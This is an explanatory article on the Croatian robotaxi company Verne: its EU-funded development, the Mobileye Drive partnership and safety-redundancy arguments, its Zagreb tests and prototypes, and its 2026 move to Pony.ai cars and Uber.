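# Verne's switch from Mobileye to Pony.ai technology for its Zagreb robotaxis

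## Verne and its promise of a self-driving taxi, 2019–2023

Verne is a Croatian company that operates a robotaxi service in Zagreb. A robotaxi is a taxi that a computer drives, with or without a person on board to supervise. Verne has also been developing its own electric taxi, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, and in 2024 it chose the Israeli company Mobileye to supply the technology for that car. The service that opened in April 2026 uses a different car, the Arcfox Alpha T5 by the Chinese manufacturer BAIC, and technology from China's Pony.ai. This leaves two questions that are easily confused: why Pony.ai's technology drives the taxis in Zagreb now, and what will drive Verne's own car.

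The company began in 2019 as Project 3 Mobility, or P3. Its best-known founder is Mate Rimac, who had already built up Rimac Automobili, a maker of fast, expensive electric cars. He started P3 with two colleagues, one of whom, Marko Pejković, was its chief executive by early 2024, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Project 3 Mobility secures EUR 100 million for autonomous electric robotaxi* (2024). The company took its present name, after the novelist Jules Verne, in June 2024, according to Domus' *Rimac to launch the Verne self-dricing robotaxi in Europe in 2026* (2024).

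P3 was always a separate company from Rimac's car business. Rimac Group's *Ursula von der Leyen visits Rimac* (2021) describes it as a sister company of Rimac Automobili, with the South Korean car maker Kia as an investor and shareholder. Two years later, SeeNews' *EU approves 179.5 mln euro Croatian state aid for robo-taxi project* listed Mate Rimac, Rimac Group and Kia among its owners. Press and officials have often confused the two companies. For example, the EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *European Commission approves €179.5 million state aid to robo-taxi project* (2023) credits the project to Rimac Automobili, but P3 received the public money and the obligations attached to it.

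### How a computer drives a taxi

A driving system is the set of sensors, computers, maps and software that drives a car. Cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, scan the surroundings many times a second. Software combines the readings into a single model of the scene, including cyclists, parked vans and bends in the lane. It matches that model to a stored map to locate the car, often to within centimetres. It then estimates where each moving object will probably be over the next few seconds, computes a path and speed that avoid them all, and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The cycle starts again within about a metre of travel.

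A human driver can correct a mistake anywhere in this loop, so it is only an annoyance. A car with no driver needs backup computers, backup braking and steering circuits, and a way to stop safely when something fails.

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, while a Level 5 car needs none anywhere a person could drive. Level 5 is harder to achieve because a Level 4 developer can choose its streets, map them in advance and keep its cars off the road when it snows, whereas a Level 5 car would have to handle an unmapped village road in fog. Robotaxi services that ran without a driver in 2023 were Level 4.

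Level 4 vehicles can still have human help from a distance. CCAM (2025), a European research partnership on automated transport, describes Level 4 vehicles whose actions and surroundings a human operator can monitor remotely. A safety operator, by contrast, is a trained person in the car who can take over the driving. A service is driverless when it runs without a safety operator, even if someone monitors it from a control room. A Level 4 system may have a safety operator during its first months on the road, so a person in the front seat doesn't show which level the system has reached. In a car with no steering wheel or pedals, a safety operator has very little means of taking over.

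Before a company can sell a vehicle model and put it on public roads, it needs type approval, the official certification of that model (also called homologation). For fully automated vehicles in the EU, European Commission rules require approval of the driving system and also set requirements for the whole vehicle. A maker that replaces the driving system late in development would therefore have to repeat at least part of the approval work, even if the bodywork stays the same.

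Car makers buy such a system from a supplier mostly because of the cost. Good driving software takes large specialist teams years to develop and requires a great deal of road data, and a supplier can spread that expense over several customers. The car maker keeps the parts it knows, such as the body, the battery and the cabin, and in P3's case the taxi service itself. But the buyer becomes dependent on the supplier. Engineers place the sensors, lay the wiring and design the backup systems around one driving system, so the car is delayed if the supplier falls behind or changes its priorities.

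### The promise of 2021

The project became public in the spring of 2021, when Croatia was deciding what to include in its National Recovery and Resilience Plan (NPOO in Croatian) for spending its share of the EU's pandemic recovery fund. In March, Balkan Green Energy News' *Rimac is developing urban mobility ecosystem with autonomous electric cars for Zagreb* (2021), citing the daily *Jutarnji list*, valued the project at €450 million, of which about €200 million could come from the plan. The Ministry of Transport had proposed including the project in the plan. By May there was an architectural competition for a "mobility center" with a square, a park, a garage and chargers, which the company wanted to finish by the end of 2022. Balkan Green Energy News' *Rimac Autmobili starts preparations for introduction of electric robot taxis in Zagreb* (2021) said the taxis would follow in 2024.

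On 8 July 2021, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen came to Croatia to present the EU's positive assessment of the plan and visited Rimac's headquarters at Sveta Nedelja, near Zagreb. Rimac Group used the visit to present the whole programme. P3 had built its first demonstrator vehicle in 2020. It expected to begin commercial operation at the end of 2024 and wanted to launch in Zagreb first. It was negotiating with about 20 cities in Europe and the Middle East and had signed cooperation agreements with several. Factories in Croatia would export tens of thousands of vehicles a year.

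The promise was ambitious for a company with one demonstrator. Rimac described the 2024 date for Zagreb as a "wish", but later accounts tend to omit this word. The July announcement specified no automation level, though later accounts also tend to describe the 2021 promise as one of Level 5 taxis. Level 5 features prominently in the 2023 State aid decision.

In the announcement, Rimac Group listed "Microsoft, the autonomous software provider, and many others" among P3's key partners. "The autonomous software provider" may describe Microsoft or a separate company that Rimac Group chose not to name. Either way, nearly two years before the Commission approved the grant, P3 planned to get at least part of its driving software from an outside partner.

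The date didn't hold. By February 2024 the plan was a service by 2026, as Balkan Green Energy News reported.

### The award of €179.5 million

The EU's recovery fund pays governments in instalments as they meet agreed milestones and targets. Croatia's plan included P3's project as one of these. The arrangements that the Croatian government concluded with the Commission in February 2022 set support for P3 at €197,093,370.

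The NPOO grant then also needed State aid approval. EU law treats public money that a government gives to a single company as State aid, which the Commission has to authorise even if the money originally came from Brussels. Croatia notified the Commission of the aid in March 2023. The European Commission's *Zatwierdzenie pomocy państwa zgodnie z art. 107 i 108 Traktatu* (2024), the Polish edition of the notice in the EU's Official Journal, dates the approval to 25 May 2023, under case number SA.101759. The grant's ceiling was now €179,499,215, about €17.6 million less than a year earlier.

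Lexxion's *A Research Project Based on Collaboration with a Research Organisation*, by the State aid scholar Phedon Nicolaides, gives the fullest account of the Commission's reasoning and quotes the decision at length. The Commission published ranges instead of exact figures. P3 expected the project to return about 5% a year, while its cost of capital was between 10% and 15%. Without aid, the project would lose between €200 million and €300 million in present value. Several private equity and venture capital funds had turned P3 down, and bank loans were not an option because the company had no track record and no income. The Commission noted that investors seemed ready to come in only once the aid had been paid out.

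The costs eligible for the grant were between €300 million and €400 million, and the grant covered 45% to 50% of them. Dividing the grant by that share narrows the range to about €360 million to €400 million. The rules would have allowed a share of up to 70%, because P3 was to work with the University of Zagreb's Faculty of Electrical Engineering and Computing and publish their joint findings.

P3 would have to repay Croatia 60% of any operating profit above the forecast in its business plan, up to the total aid received plus interest. The clause was aimed mainly at expansion to other cities. In 2021 Rimac Group had spoken of talks with some 20 cities and of signed agreements, but according to the Commission's decision, as Nicolaides quotes it, P3 "does not have concrete plans" for other cities and left all revenue from them out of its business plan. Both can be true, since cooperation agreements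 may not be binding. Leaving out that revenue made the project look less profitable and the need for aid larger, which the Commission addressed with the repayment clause.

### What the grant required

The version of Croatia's plan that the Council of the EU (2023) adopted describes a "new urban mobility ecosystem" made up of fully autonomous electric vehicles, special infrastructure linked to public transport, and a software platform to run the whole system. The plan sets five numbered targets and milestones for this system. The table lists their dates alongside those in the earlier arrangements.

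| No. | What Croatia or P3 had to deliver | Terms of February 2022 | Terms of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 60 verification prototypes, with tests of the prototypes and of the driving systems | First quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 |
| 120 | New Croatian legislation on autonomous driving | Second quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2024 |
| 121 | Award of the research grant | €197,093,370 by the end of 2025 | €179,499,215 by the end of 2025 |
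| 122 | Autonomous vehicles adapted to disabled passengers, and working infrastructure | End of 2025 | End of 2025 |
| 123 | 50,000 free ride vouchers for people with disabilities or difficulty using other transport | First quarter of 2026 | First quarter of 2026 |

A verification prototype is a late-stage test vehicle with all the characteristics of the final one. The revision gave P3 an extra year to build its 60 prototypes but did not change the deadline for the finished vehicles. This cut the time between the two deadlines from 21 months to nine, and P3 had not yet set up an assembly line.

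The grant paid only for research and development, up to the completion of a first prototype and the start of work on the verification prototypes. The targets went further, to vehicles with sliding doors and room for a wheelchair, and to vouchers valid for at least five years. P3 had to fund the rest through private investors and regional aid that Croatia intended to provide separately. Croatia promised the EU a taxi service as part of the measure, but the grant covered only the research leading to it, so it is slightly imprecise to say that the grant required the service. The 60 prototypes later passed a first check in the European Commission's *Positive preliminary assessment of the satisfactory fulfilment of milestones and targets* (2026). P3's successor had received €89.7 million in advance payments, according to bne IntelliNews' *Croatia's robotaxi project faces scrutiny over €89.7mn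 EU funding*.

### Was a home-grown driving system a condition?

The wording of the grant gives little support to the claim, made by some commentators on the change of supplier, that it obliged P3 to develop its own driving system in Croatia. If it had, the choice of Mobileye would already have been a problem before the switch to Pony.ai.

In target 119, the Council of the EU asked for "development" of the vehicle platform and battery systems, but "testing" of the driving systems. Neither the target nor the description of the measure specifies who should make the driving systems. The 2022 arrangements were no stricter. For each prototype, Croatia had to show a certificate that P3, the manufacturer, had built and tested it to P3's own design and technical requirements.

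The State aid decision also left room for a licensed driving system. Its list of eligible costs includes research under contract, and knowledge and patents "bought or licensed from outside sources". This is a standard category in EU research aid, so it doesn't prove that P3 meant to license one. Nicolaides also reports the Commission's finding that the aid was not conditional on the use of national products, equipment or services. A requirement that the driving system be Croatian would have conflicted with that finding, but one that P3 write the software itself, wherever its engineers worked, perhaps would not have.

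Paragraphs 20 to 31 of the decision, which describe the project's nine work packages, could still support the claim, but Nicolaides quotes only a fragment of them. The Commission approved the aid for research beyond the global state of the art, and one of the packages may well commit P3 to developing some driving software of its own. Even so, a research task is a weaker commitment than a ban on buying from suppliers, and I would want to see the relevant paragraph before believing there was a ban.

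The mention of Level 5 is harder to reconcile with what followed, and it supported the case for the aid in two ways. To approve the aid, the Commission had to be satisfied that P3 wouldn't simply carry out a cheaper version of the project without it. The Commission called a smaller or less ambitious project implausible because the research phase was necessary to develop "the level 5 fully autonomous electric vehicle". It also looked for a normal rate of return to compare with P3's, but Croatia had told it that no similar Level 5 project existed, so it had no benchmark.

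The ambition that the Commission cited in May 2023 is missing from the targets on which Croatia's payments depended. The Council's text asks for vehicles "capable of performing all dynamic driving functions without any driver-person assistance", and a Level 4 car fits that description as long as it stays inside its mapped area. P3 could therefore meet the targets without achieving the ambition. By 2024 the company had settled on building Mobileye's technology into its own vehicle, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *P3, Mobileye to cooperate on autonomous vehicles*. Domus reported that the two-seater P3 presented in June 2024 was a Level 4 car.

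## Mobileye as Verne's technology supplier, 2024–2025

Mobileye, majority-owned by the American chip maker Intel, supplies car makers with cameras, chips and software. By early 2024 about 170 million vehicles contained its technology, most of it for assisting human drivers. On 13 February 2024, Mobileye (2024) and P3, as Verne was then called, announced "a collaboration to explore a new mobility service". P3's own vehicle would use Mobileye Drive, Mobileye's Level 4 driving system. The two companies aimed to start testing in Zagreb in 2024 and to open the service there in 2026.

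In the February announcement, P3's chief executive, Marko Pejković, said Mobileye had "proved to be a great partner", which suggests that the two companies had already worked together. On 26 June, when P3 became Verne, Mobileye (2024) wrote that they had been cooperating "for the past several years". Their first contact was therefore in 2022 at the latest, and perhaps in 2021, when Rimac Group listed an unnamed "autonomous software provider" among P3's partners. Mobileye may have been that provider, but neither release says so.

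Some people in Croatia claim that Mobileye was involved "from the start". This is fair for the two-seater that Verne showed to the public, and The Next Web (2026) also describes Mobileye's system as the original plan. The releases don't go back far enough to show whether Mobileye was involved when P3 was founded in 2019 or in the first demonstrator of 2020.

The Recursive's *Will European Robotaxi Dream Survive Its Own Hype?*, published in March 2026, makes the opposite mistake, dating Verne's decision to buy in its driving technology to 2025. Both 2024 releases show that the decision came earlier. Mate Rimac had hinted at it even before those releases. Autoblog's *Rimac is developing a robotaxi ecosystem it wants to launch in 2026*, published in early January 2024, quotes him as saying that the driving system is "maybe" not what sets one robotaxi company apart from another. His comment suggests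 that P3 was not planning to beat its rivals with its own driving software.

Neither release gives the deal's price, duration or number of vehicles, or indicates whether Verne had promised to use only Mobileye's system. In early 2025, Lider's *Verne's CEO, Rimac's robotaxi project, leaves the company* reported that Rimac had bought a "complete" system from Mobileye, which could mean a licence, a development contract or an order for hardware.

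### How Mobileye Drive works

Mobileye's *Product Portfolio* (2024) gives the specification at the time of the deal: 13 cameras, radars on all sides of the car, three lidars and four of Mobileye's EyeQ6 High chips. The radars are imaging radars, which can resolve an object's rough shape. Nine of the cameras take 8-megapixel pictures. In the sample layout on Mobileye's product page, these include a wide and a narrow view ahead, a camera for traffic lights, and pairs facing diagonally forwards and backwards. The other four cameras are smaller and cover the area right around the car.

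Mobileye's 2022 test car carried 11 cameras, six radars and nine lidars, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The 2024 system needed fewer lidars. The 2024 brochure listed 2025 as the planned start of production, with a warning that such dates were projections and might slip.

Mobileye divides driving into perception, which establishes what is around the car, and driving policy, which decides what to do about it. It handles the two very differently because perception has right and wrong answers, such as whether there is a car in front, whereas two good drivers may disagree about whether to yield at a junction.

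Mobileye built two perception subsystems, one that makes a complete model of the scene from cameras alone and another that does so from radars and lidars alone. Many developers instead merge the readings from all their sensors into one model, a method called sensor fusion. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), Mobileye objects that sensors used this way fill gaps left by one another, so the car may not be able to drive if one type drops out. To make sure that each subsystem could drive by itself, Mobileye ran two separate test fleets, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar. The finished system relies mainly on the cameras and uses the radar and lidar as a backup.

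Each subsystem also has some internal duplication. For example, the camera software looks for vehicles in two ways. One method recognises a vehicle's appearance in a single image, and the other triangulates from several cameras' views to detect solid objects.

Mobileye builds its detailed map from data that vehicles with its equipment collect as their owners drive, a process it calls Road Experience Management (REM). The map records the features of each road and how people tend to drive on it. It gives the car a second source of information about things its sensors may detect poorly, such as the course of a lane.

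For driving policy, Mobileye uses a set of formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020), an Intel paper, explains the five rules. The car must keep a safe distance from the car in front, must not cut in recklessly, and must give way when another driver wrongly takes the right of way. It must slow down where something could be hiding a pedestrian, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

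The first rule shows how a vague duty becomes a calculation. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as a driver reasonably might, at a rate *B*. The robotaxi needs a response time *t*, during which it might still be accelerating at a rate *a*, and then brakes at a rate *b*. If the robotaxi is travelling at speed *v* and the car in front at speed *u*, the smallest safe gap is

*d* = *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

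The first two terms are the distance covered before the brakes come on, the third is the robotaxi's braking distance, and the last is the distance the car in front covers while stopping. For example, if both cars are travelling at about 50 km/h (14 metres per second), with a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking at 4 m/s² for the robotaxi and 8 m/s² for the car in front, the gap is about 23 metres. If the robotaxi had to allow for a racing car that could brake twice as hard, the gap would grow to about 29 metres. Weast uses the racing car to explain that the rules assume only reasonable behaviour because a car that prepared for everything would hold up traffic. Regulators could adjust the assumptions to local habits.

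RSS also means that the software does not have to predict what each driver will do next, because it only has to prepare for the worst reasonable case. Mobileye concludes that a car following the rules will never cause an accident. This guarantee covers only accidents that the robotaxi causes, and it holds only while perception is correct, so safety depends almost entirely on the two perception subsystems.

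### The redundancy argument

Mobileye measures perception by the mean time between failures that could lead to a crash, and compares this with a human driver's record. ITS International's *Intel outlines AV limits perception* (2021) reports how Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, estimates the human figure. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about six million crashes, or one per 500,000 miles. If a driver is at fault in half of them, there is one at-fault crash per million miles, or per 50,000 hours of driving at an average of 20 miles per hour.

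Weast starts from the same 50,000 hours but sets a target of at least 10 million hours between failures. He argues that merely beating 50,000 hours isn't enough, because a fleet of a million robotaxis that each failed once in a million hours would still have an accident every hour.

The redundancy argument is that two much weaker subsystems can together reach this target. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. The combined system then goes 100 million hours between failures, ten times the target. Weast calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but by his own figure for humans it is 2,000 times. He also treats two failures in the same hour as simultaneous. Many sensing failures would last only seconds, so this assumption understates the benefit.

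The argument also greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. To be 95% confident that a system fails no more than once in a given number of hours, engineers have to run it without a failure for about three times as long. For a single system with a target of 100 million hours, that is 300 million hours, and a major software update could mean starting again. For two subsystems with targets of 10,000 hours, it is about 30,000 hours each, which 100 cars could cover in a few months. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* gives matching figures of "hundreds of millions" of hours for fused sensors and "tens of thousands" for the company's own design.

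A subsystem that fails once in 10,000 hours fails five times as often as Weast's human driver, so the safety estimate depends heavily on the multiplication. Two such subsystems make a very safe car only if they rarely fail together.

### Failures with a shared cause

Cameras and lidars often fail for different reasons. Low sun, for instance, can dazzle a camera without affecting a lidar. But heavy rain or fog can degrade both, a map error could mislead both, and a fault in the power supply or the computers could disable both. Shashua has compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. The comparison works well for software bugs but poorly for a single event that could disable both phones, such as being dropped in water.

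*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) calculates how such shared causes affect the probability that both subsystems fail together. If each subsystem fails with probability *p*, and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, that probability is approximately *ρp* + *p*². When failures are rare, the correlation is roughly the share of one subsystem's failures that coincide with a failure of the other, so a correlation of 0.01 means that about one camera failure in 100 coincides with a failure of the radar and lidar subsystem.

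The table applies their formula to Weast's figure of one failure in 10,000 hours for each subsystem.

| Correlation between failures | Hours between joint failures | Compared with a human driver (50,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 100 million | 2,000 times better |
| 0.001 | 9 million | 180 times better |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 20 times better |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | Twice as good |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 2.5 times worse |

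Even a correlation of 0.001 leaves the system slightly short of the 10-million-hour target.

Gottschalk and his colleagues measured this correlation in pairs of simple image-recognition networks, using handwritten letters and small colour photographs. When both networks were trained on the same pictures, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.74. Training them on separate pictures lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66. Showing the networks three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a simple stand-in for different sensors, lowered it further, but not enough for the redundancy argument to hold. These networks were far worse than anything in a car, and Gottschalk and his colleagues point out that the results don't carry over directly to cameras, radar and lidar. If anything, the results support Mobileye's decision to separate its subsystems by type of sensor. But they also show that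 building two systems doesn't automatically make them independent.

Mobileye's RSS paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), assumes only that failures are approximately independent. It includes a correction factor, *c*, by which the probability of a joint failure may exceed the product of the individual probabilities. But *c* can be large, reaching about 100 if each system fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures have a correlation of 0.01.

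The more serious difficulty is proving that the correlation is low. Gottschalk and his colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, because joint failures are so rare. For a target of 10 million hours, it would take at least 27 million hours of driving. Mobileye's tens of thousands of hours can therefore show that each subsystem is good enough by itself, but not that the two fail independently. Mobileye also has billions of miles of data from its customers' cars, but many of those cars have only a front camera, so they provide little evidence of how often cameras and lidars fail together.

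A drawback of the design is that the car also reacts to the false alarms of both subsystems, because the chances of missing an object multiply only if the car reacts whenever either subsystem detects one. Weast regards false alarms as mostly a matter of comfort, since a car that brakes unnecessarily is safe as long as the driver behind keeps a proper distance. The 2017 paper treats them as a more serious problem and addresses it with a majority vote among three subsystems, but Mobileye Drive has only two.

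None of this means that Mobileye Drive was unsafe. By late 2024 Mobileye's own approach, described in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024), treated a long time between failures as "critical" but insufficient, and added a duty to eliminate unreasonable risks. The multiplication is a sound reason to expect two separate subsystems to be safer than one, but only joint testing on the road could establish how much safer.

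### The car that Mobileye was to drive

Verne designed the two-seater on a new platform, solely for automated driving. It had no dashboard, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Rimac presents Verne autonomous electric robotaxi*. The car was about the size of a Volkswagen Golf and could drive for 14 hours on one charge, according to *Rimac Introduces Robotaxi*, a page by SAFU, the Croatian agency that checks and settles EU-funded projects. Passengers would enter through sliding doors and sit in front of a 43-inch screen.

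Schwarzer noted in *Robotaxi Rimac Verne* that the designers had fitted the cameras, radar and lidar into the body inconspicuously, though they remained visible. With no driver who needed to see out, the car needed neither rear-view mirrors nor windscreen wipers. The only control was the "median", a switch between the seats that passengers could use to stop or start the car.

Mobileye was to supply the hardware and software that drove the car. Verne would supply nearly everything else: the vehicle, the app for ordering rides, the software for managing the fleet, a depot called the Mothership for charging and cleaning, and a factory at Lučko, south of Zagreb. Mobileye's product page therefore lists Verne both as a car maker that builds Mobileye Drive into its vehicles and as an operator that uses it. The companies published little about exactly how they divided the work, such as who was responsible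 for backup braking and steering or who would prove to the authorities that the complete car was safe.

The design made it hard to start gradually with a safety operator on board, so Mobileye Drive would have had to be ready for driverless operation before the car carried its first paying passenger.

### The unveiling

Mate Rimac presented the two-seater on 26 June 2024 at the group's campus in Kerestinec, near Zagreb. Prime Minister Andrej Plenković, ministers and investors attended. Verne now had agreements with 11 cities, two more than in February. The Auto Channel's *Verne* (2024), which carries the company's press release, repeats the plan to open in Zagreb in 2026.

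When Rimac called the car with the app during the presentation, it didn't come. According to Lider's *Rimac's Robotaxi*, he told the audience that the team had done this 100 times, then continued. In *Rimac unveils autonomous taxi service Verne*, a report for Croatia's public broadcaster, Miličić (2024) blamed a mechanical error.

The incident did lasting damage to Verne's reputation in Croatia, but it is weak evidence about Mobileye's technology. The Recursive's editor recalled almost two years later that a flustered man in the front row had a joystick in his hand. If he was meant to steer the car, Mobileye Drive wasn't driving it. But the joystick may instead have been a safety precaution. Neither news reports from the time nor the companies' releases show whether the car on stage contained a working driving system.

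### Tests in Zagreb

*Rimac's Verne Robotaxis Begin Test Drives in Zagreb* (Simmonds, 2025) gives the fullest account of the road tests, based on a report in the Croatian business daily *Poslovni dnevnik* at the end of March 2025. Verne and Mobileye had been testing in the city since June 2024, always with safety operators. The cars had driven through the centre, Novi Zagreb, the airport and other districts, an area of about 90 square kilometres. Verne had also mapped the whole city, which took more than 500 hours and 11,700 kilometres of driving in all weathers.

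At the start of 2025, Verne added its own app and fleet-management software to the tests so it could try out a whole ride, from order to destination. Pejković said the company would enlarge the test fleet in the autumn. He stressed that private investors were paying for the additional cars and the tests of the service.

Simmonds doesn't identify the cars. They were probably not finished two-seaters, because a safety operator could hardly have taken over in one. They may have been Renault Espaces or NIO ES8s. T3's *EV supercar maker Rimac is turning its hand to autonomous robotaxis*, citing *Autocar*, reported around the beginning of 2024 that P3 was using an Espace, a family car, as a test platform. Mobileye's own test car for Mobileye Drive was the ES8, a Chinese electric car, which the company drove in Detroit (Mobileye, 2022) and prepared for German roads (Mobileye, 2023). The ES8 seems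 likelier for joint tests because Mobileye had already built its system into it, but this is an inference from Mobileye's work in other countries.

Tests in a NIO are limited evidence of how far the partnership had got. They would show that Mobileye Drive could handle Zagreb's trams and junctions, but very little about whether it worked in Verne's two-seater, where the sensors sit in different places and the brakes and steering respond differently.

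### Work in Britain and the departure of Darren Gwynne

Verne developed part of the two-seater in England. Its subsidiary, Project 3 Mobility R&D UK, had an office at Wellesbourne in Warwickshire and tested vehicle systems there. Croatia's transport ministry also named HORIBA MIRA, a large British testing complex, as a location. When the Croatian news site Index asked why an EU-funded project was testing outside the EU, Verne replied that most of the testing would be done within the EU and that private money covered the subsidiary's costs.

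Darren Gwynne, who ran the British office, left on 31 December 2024. He had spent most of his career at Honda, joined Verne in 2020 and later became its chief operating officer. According to Lider, which relayed Index's report, he was Verne's chief executive from September 2024, so he held the post for at most about four months. Pejković held that title in June 2024 and again by March 2025. Verne gave no reason for Gwynne's departure, which became public only because Index found it in the British company register.

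The timing was awkward because Gwynne's experience was in supply chains and series production, and Verne was three months from the deadline for its 60 verification prototypes, one of the NPOO grant's targets.

### The 60 prototypes

In the weeks before the deadline, Index asked how many prototypes existed. Verne replied that it was "in the process of creating" them and gave no number. The ministry couldn't name the body that would approve them. On 30 March Simmonds reported that a first batch was undergoing approval and that some of the others were still being built. By then Pejković was describing the deadline differently, saying Verne would have all 60 approved by the time Croatia sent its payment request to the European Commission.

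Verification took until the end of the year. Simmonds (2025), in *Robotaxis to Drive on Zagreb's Roads Next Year?*, reported on 6 December that the Croatian Vehicle Centre (CVH) had verified all 60 vehicles at Verne's temporary production site in Sveta Nedelja. This met one of the 17 conditions for an EU payment of about €897 million. The money was for Croatia's recovery plan as a whole, although some headlines made it look like a payment to Rimac.

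CVH said it had confirmed that Verne had built the prototypes and that certain tests had taken place. It hadn't carried out those tests or tested the driving system. The verification therefore doesn't show how well Mobileye Drive worked, or whether it was installed in more than a few of the cars.

Rimac had shown the prototypes in a video in late November. McDee's *Rimac beats Tesla to the punch with the 60-strong Verne robotaxi fleet* (2025) described 60 "finished" prototypes, and CarBuzz's *Check Mate, Elon* (2025) described a fleet of robotaxis "ready to go". Rimac was more modest, saying that the cars were at different stages of development, as Dispatches Europe's *Verne's robotaxis on pace to take to Croatia's roads early in 2026* also reported. Verne had built them for crash tests, wind tunnels, and measurements of vibration, durability and energy use, so many never needed to drive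 themselves. CarBuzz also took the missing steering wheel as a strong sign of Level 5, although a Level 4 car can do without one too.

### Driving results

There is almost no public information on how well Mobileye Drive drove in Zagreb. The 90 square kilometres is the area where the test cars drove, and the 500 hours and 11,700 kilometres are figures for the mapping. Neither Verne nor Mobileye appears to have published how far the system drove by itself, how many test cars there were, or how often safety operators had to take over. There is also no public evidence that any car made a driverless trip on Zagreb's streets in 2024 or 2025.

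Developers often keep such figures private, so their absence doesn't prove that the results were poor, but without them outsiders can't tell whether Mobileye Drive was close to ready. Even if all the mapping hours had been automated driving, they would equal a twentieth of the 10,000 hours that Weast expects a single subsystem to run between failures. The larger test fleet that Pejković had promised for autumn 2025 would have produced better evidence, but it doesn't appear in the reports on the prototypes at the end of that year.

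## The March 2026 announcement without Mobileye

On 26 March 2026, about four months after the 60 prototypes passed their check, Verne announced that it would launch in Zagreb with a different car and driving system. Pony.ai distributed the press release, *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber Partner to Launch Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026), for itself, Verne and the American ride-hailing company Uber.

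### Who does what

Pony.ai supplies the Gen-7 driving system in the Arcfox Alpha T5. Verne owns the fleet and, according to Reuters' *Uber, Pony.ai and Verne team up to launch Europe's first robotaxi service* (2026), manages day-to-day operations. Uber adds the rides to its app, and passengers can also order them through Verne's app. Verne coordinates the use of the cars across both apps.

Verne also leads the work of getting European regulatory approval, which may help Pony.ai considerably. In *Europe*, a brief for the electric-vehicle news site EVwire, Juurikas (2026) pointed out that most of Pony.ai's other European partnerships seemed to depend on the car group Stellantis, so Verne could be the partner that brings the Arcfox to Europe. A test car in Zagreb still had "Project 3 Mobility" on its side, which Juurikas thought might be Verne's official company name.

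In 2024, Verne planned to build the car as well as run the fleet and the app. It kept the fleet and the app, but for the opening in Zagreb, Pony.ai was to provide both the technology and the vehicle, according to The Next Web's *Uber, Pony.ai, and Rimac’s Verne announce Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service* (2026). "Switching supplier" is therefore slightly misleading, because Verne set its two-seater aside for the opening and used a car that already had a driving system, rather than replacing Mobileye's computers in the two-seater with Pony.ai's.

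The companies didn't explain who would pay for the cars. They called Verne the fleet owner but also referred to "Pony.ai's robotaxis", and they gave no purchase price, lease terms or split of the fares.

### Uber's planned investment

According to the release, Uber "intends to invest" in Verne and to support its expansion as a strategic partner. The companies gave no amount, date or size of stake. Later reports went further than this stated intention. That evening, Badovinac (2026), in *Vern to launch Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb*, a report for Croatia's public broadcaster, quoted a statement from Verne's side that Uber "will also invest". By 8 April, The Next Web's *Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service is live in Zagreb* (2026) described Uber as already "investing", still without giving a sum.

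The plan fits Uber's approach elsewhere. Uber sold its own self-driving unit, ATG, to the American company Aurora in 2020 and has since built its robotaxi business through partners. The Next Web's March article lists similar arrangements with the Chinese developers Momenta and WeRide. Pony.ai also had other partners, including Bolt, one of Uber's main European competitors.

Uber's investment could matter more to Verne than the Uber app. A fleet owner has to raise money for vehicles before they earn any fares, and Verne's last large funding round, of €100 million, was in February 2024. Juurikas suggested that Uber's investment would either help Verne raise its next round or partly replace that round, depending on how Verne's talks with other investors had gone. He had no figures for this, and the companies hadn't mentioned another round.

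He also saw a benefit for Verne's own two-seaters. Once they were ready, they could find passengers through Uber from the first day, even if Verne's app still had few users.

### "Soon", and later thousands

The companies promised to start in Zagreb "soon". The Next Web reported that they were already testing Pony.ai's cars on the city's roads and preparing to charge fares, but that they declined to give a launch date. *This European Supercar Maker Is Putting Robotaxis On Uber*, from the transport technology newsletter Ride AI, gave the second half of 2026 as the target for paid rides. That target isn't in the release, and the service opened to the public earlier, 13 days after the announcement.

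After Zagreb, the companies planned "a fleet of thousands of robotaxis over the next few years". According to the summary at the top of the release, the partnership would start in Zagreb "before expanding to additional cities in Europe and beyond", but in the main text the expansion would happen "over time, potentially". Neither gives a second city or a number of cars for Zagreb. The Recursive called the promise vague, "thankfully for the trio", given how Verne's earlier, more exact dates had turned out.

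The plan became more specific in August, when Euronews' *Uber and China’s Pony AI to launch over 2,000 robotaxis across Europe* (2026) reported how many vehicles the two companies planned to launch. These should not all be counted as Verne's, since Uber and Pony.ai also work with other companies.

In March, Verne hadn't disclosed which districts would get the first cars or when the general public could ride. The Recursive expected the initial phase to be open only to Verne's employees. Regulatory approval was still pending.

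The companies also did not state in the release whether anyone would sit in the front seat. They called the robotaxi service "commercial", which means only that passengers pay. Badovinac announced a "driverless taxi service", but the cars in Zagreb carried safety operators when the service opened.

### What was missing

Neither Mobileye nor the two-seater appears in the release. Both had been the main news in 2024, first in Mobileye's February release and again in June, when Mobileye led its account of Verne's unveiling with the "purpose-built car design".

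| | Announcements of 2024 | Announcement of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Mobileye Drive | Pony.ai's Gen-7 |
| Car | Verne's own two-seater | Arcfox Alpha T5 by BAIC |
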